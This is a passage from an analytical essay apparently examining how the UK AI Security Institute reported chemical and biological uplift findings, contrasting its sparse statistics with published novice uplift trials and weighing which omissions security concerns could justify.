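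The last column of the table is an inference from the width of the published interval. In a simple study with two groups, the standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a to d are the numbers of successes and failures in each group. If the interval is the usual 95% interval, which the institute did not specify, it implies a standard error of about 0.26. Rare successes make the interval wider, so with a low base rate the study would have had to be very large to produce an interval this narrow.

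The study is unlikely to have had 1,800 people, so the base rate was probably well above 2%. The study must have had at least 130 results in each group, whatever the base rate. Both inferences fail if each person wrote several protocols or if the institute used a more elaborate statistical model. The institute's two chem-bio posts from 2026 give neither the base rate nor the number of participants.

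Journalists also did not have the base rate, the share of non-experts who can write a feasible protocol without AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news story from when the report was released, said that AI makes it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write one. That figure is about right only if almost nobody succeeds without AI. At a base rate of 40%, it would imply a success rate of almost 200% with AI, which is impossible.

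The story also said that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory. But the Trends Report describes laboratory checks only on some protocols that AI models wrote. The uplift study measured what people wrote, not what they did in a laboratory. The institute correctly wrote "odds" rather than "likely", but it left out the number that would have made the difference clear to reporters.

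Researchers also misreport odds ratios as accuracy ratios in their own work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) wrote in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. They also reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so a reader can see that novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate.

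### Novices in the laboratory

AISI has published even less to support its most worrying chem-bio claim, that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that heavier users do better. Two trials from February 2026 show that evaluators can publish much more about this kind of study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the closer match. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

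Participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. They had a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, the number of people who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

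AI made no measurable difference to how many people completed all three tasks, with four finishing in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

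The study was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. But the Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, so both describe roughly the same generation.

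The institute's sentence about novices would be a true summary of this trial, in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks both with and without AI. Because the institute gives no comparison group, a reader can't tell from its sentence whether AI helped. The claim about heavier users is also uncertain. Among the people who used AI in the trial, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of growing cells successfully, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with both the institute's finding and no effect.

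If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the trial's core tasks by the institute's figure of 4.7, from a base rate of 6.6%, about 19 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The tasks were different, so this doesn't contradict the institute's result, but it suggests that readers shouldn't assume a better protocol on paper leads to success in the lab. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were already sceptical of paper exercises as a proxy for real threats.

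A reader also cannot safely fill in a missing base rate with an expert's guess. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Their predictions were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times for the AI group.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI or SecureBio, studied work on a computer instead. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. The tasks came from eight sets of biology tests and took up to 13 hours.

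Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, scored 22%. On the eighth set, the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which may have removed most of AI's advantage. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

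Readers can also see the study's weaknesses because the researchers disclosed them. Ten people is a very small group, everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few participants found questions from two public tests posted online in full. People who run human trials therefore have the same reason as model-testers to keep some questions private.

| Study | Novices | Result without AI | Result with AI | Models named | Safeguards |
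|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, writing protocols | Not given | Not given | 4.7 times the odds | No | Not given |
| AISI, laboratory | Not given | Not given | "Can succeed" | No | Not given |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 | 6.6% finished the core tasks | 5.2% finished | Yes | Outer filters off |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer | 57 | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% accuracy | Yes | On |

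To compare the institute's laboratory claim with Hong and colleagues' trial, a reader would need to know how many novices took part, what they had to do, how many succeeded without AI, and how the institute judged success. It would also help to know how the institute measured model use, and whether it decided to look at heavy users before or after seeing the results.

### Which omissions security could justify

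The Trends Report fails 15 criteria, and security concerns could partly explain four of those failures. Describing the threat might draw attention to a promising route to causing harm, and publishing a real sample question, a detailed rubric or a working prompt that defeats safeguards might help an attacker directly. Even for these criteria, McCaslin and colleagues accept a redacted question, a general description of the rubric, or confirmation from an outsider who has seen the details. The institute could also have published a harmless question, since its question sets include general chemistry and biology.

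Two more, the model versions and their safeguards, are probably missing because of the companies' interests or because the report was about trends. There is no obvious security reason to withhold the other nine, which include the number of experts, the time they had, who wrote the answer key, and how often the automatic grader agreed with people. The same is true of the group sizes and base rates in the uplift studies, which STREAM's criteria don't cover.

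The best evidence that these facts are safe to publish is that careful people have published them. In May 2024 the institute disclosed the experts' time limit, how many experts answered each question in most subjects, and how often the grader agreed with humans. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' study and approved publication. The board was not wholly independent, because two of the study's funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on it.

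Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their paper was an attention hazard because it tells readers that AI can lower a barrier. They decided that hiding the finding would do more harm, so they published overall results without operational detail. Anthropic has disclosed similar facts about a more sensitive exercise. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the company asked groups of 8 to 10 people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and disclosed the group sizes, the time limit, what each group could use and who graded the plans.

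Publishing a high base rate, for example that 40% of non-experts can write a feasible protocol for producing a virus with only a search engine, might encourage someone to try. That risk is real, but small compared with the risk from what the institute has already published, which is that AI models can write feasible protocols and that novices using them do much better. The risk doesn't arise if the base rate is low, and it can't justify withholding the number of participants.

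The institute may have had more innocent reasons for leaving out statistical detail. It wrote the Trends Report for a general audience, and the detail would have made the report longer and harder to read. It may also have been saving the details for scientific papers, since it said it aimed to release more of its laboratory results. But when McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of their criteria. For the protocol study, four numbers would be enough: how many people were in each group, and how many of them succeeded.
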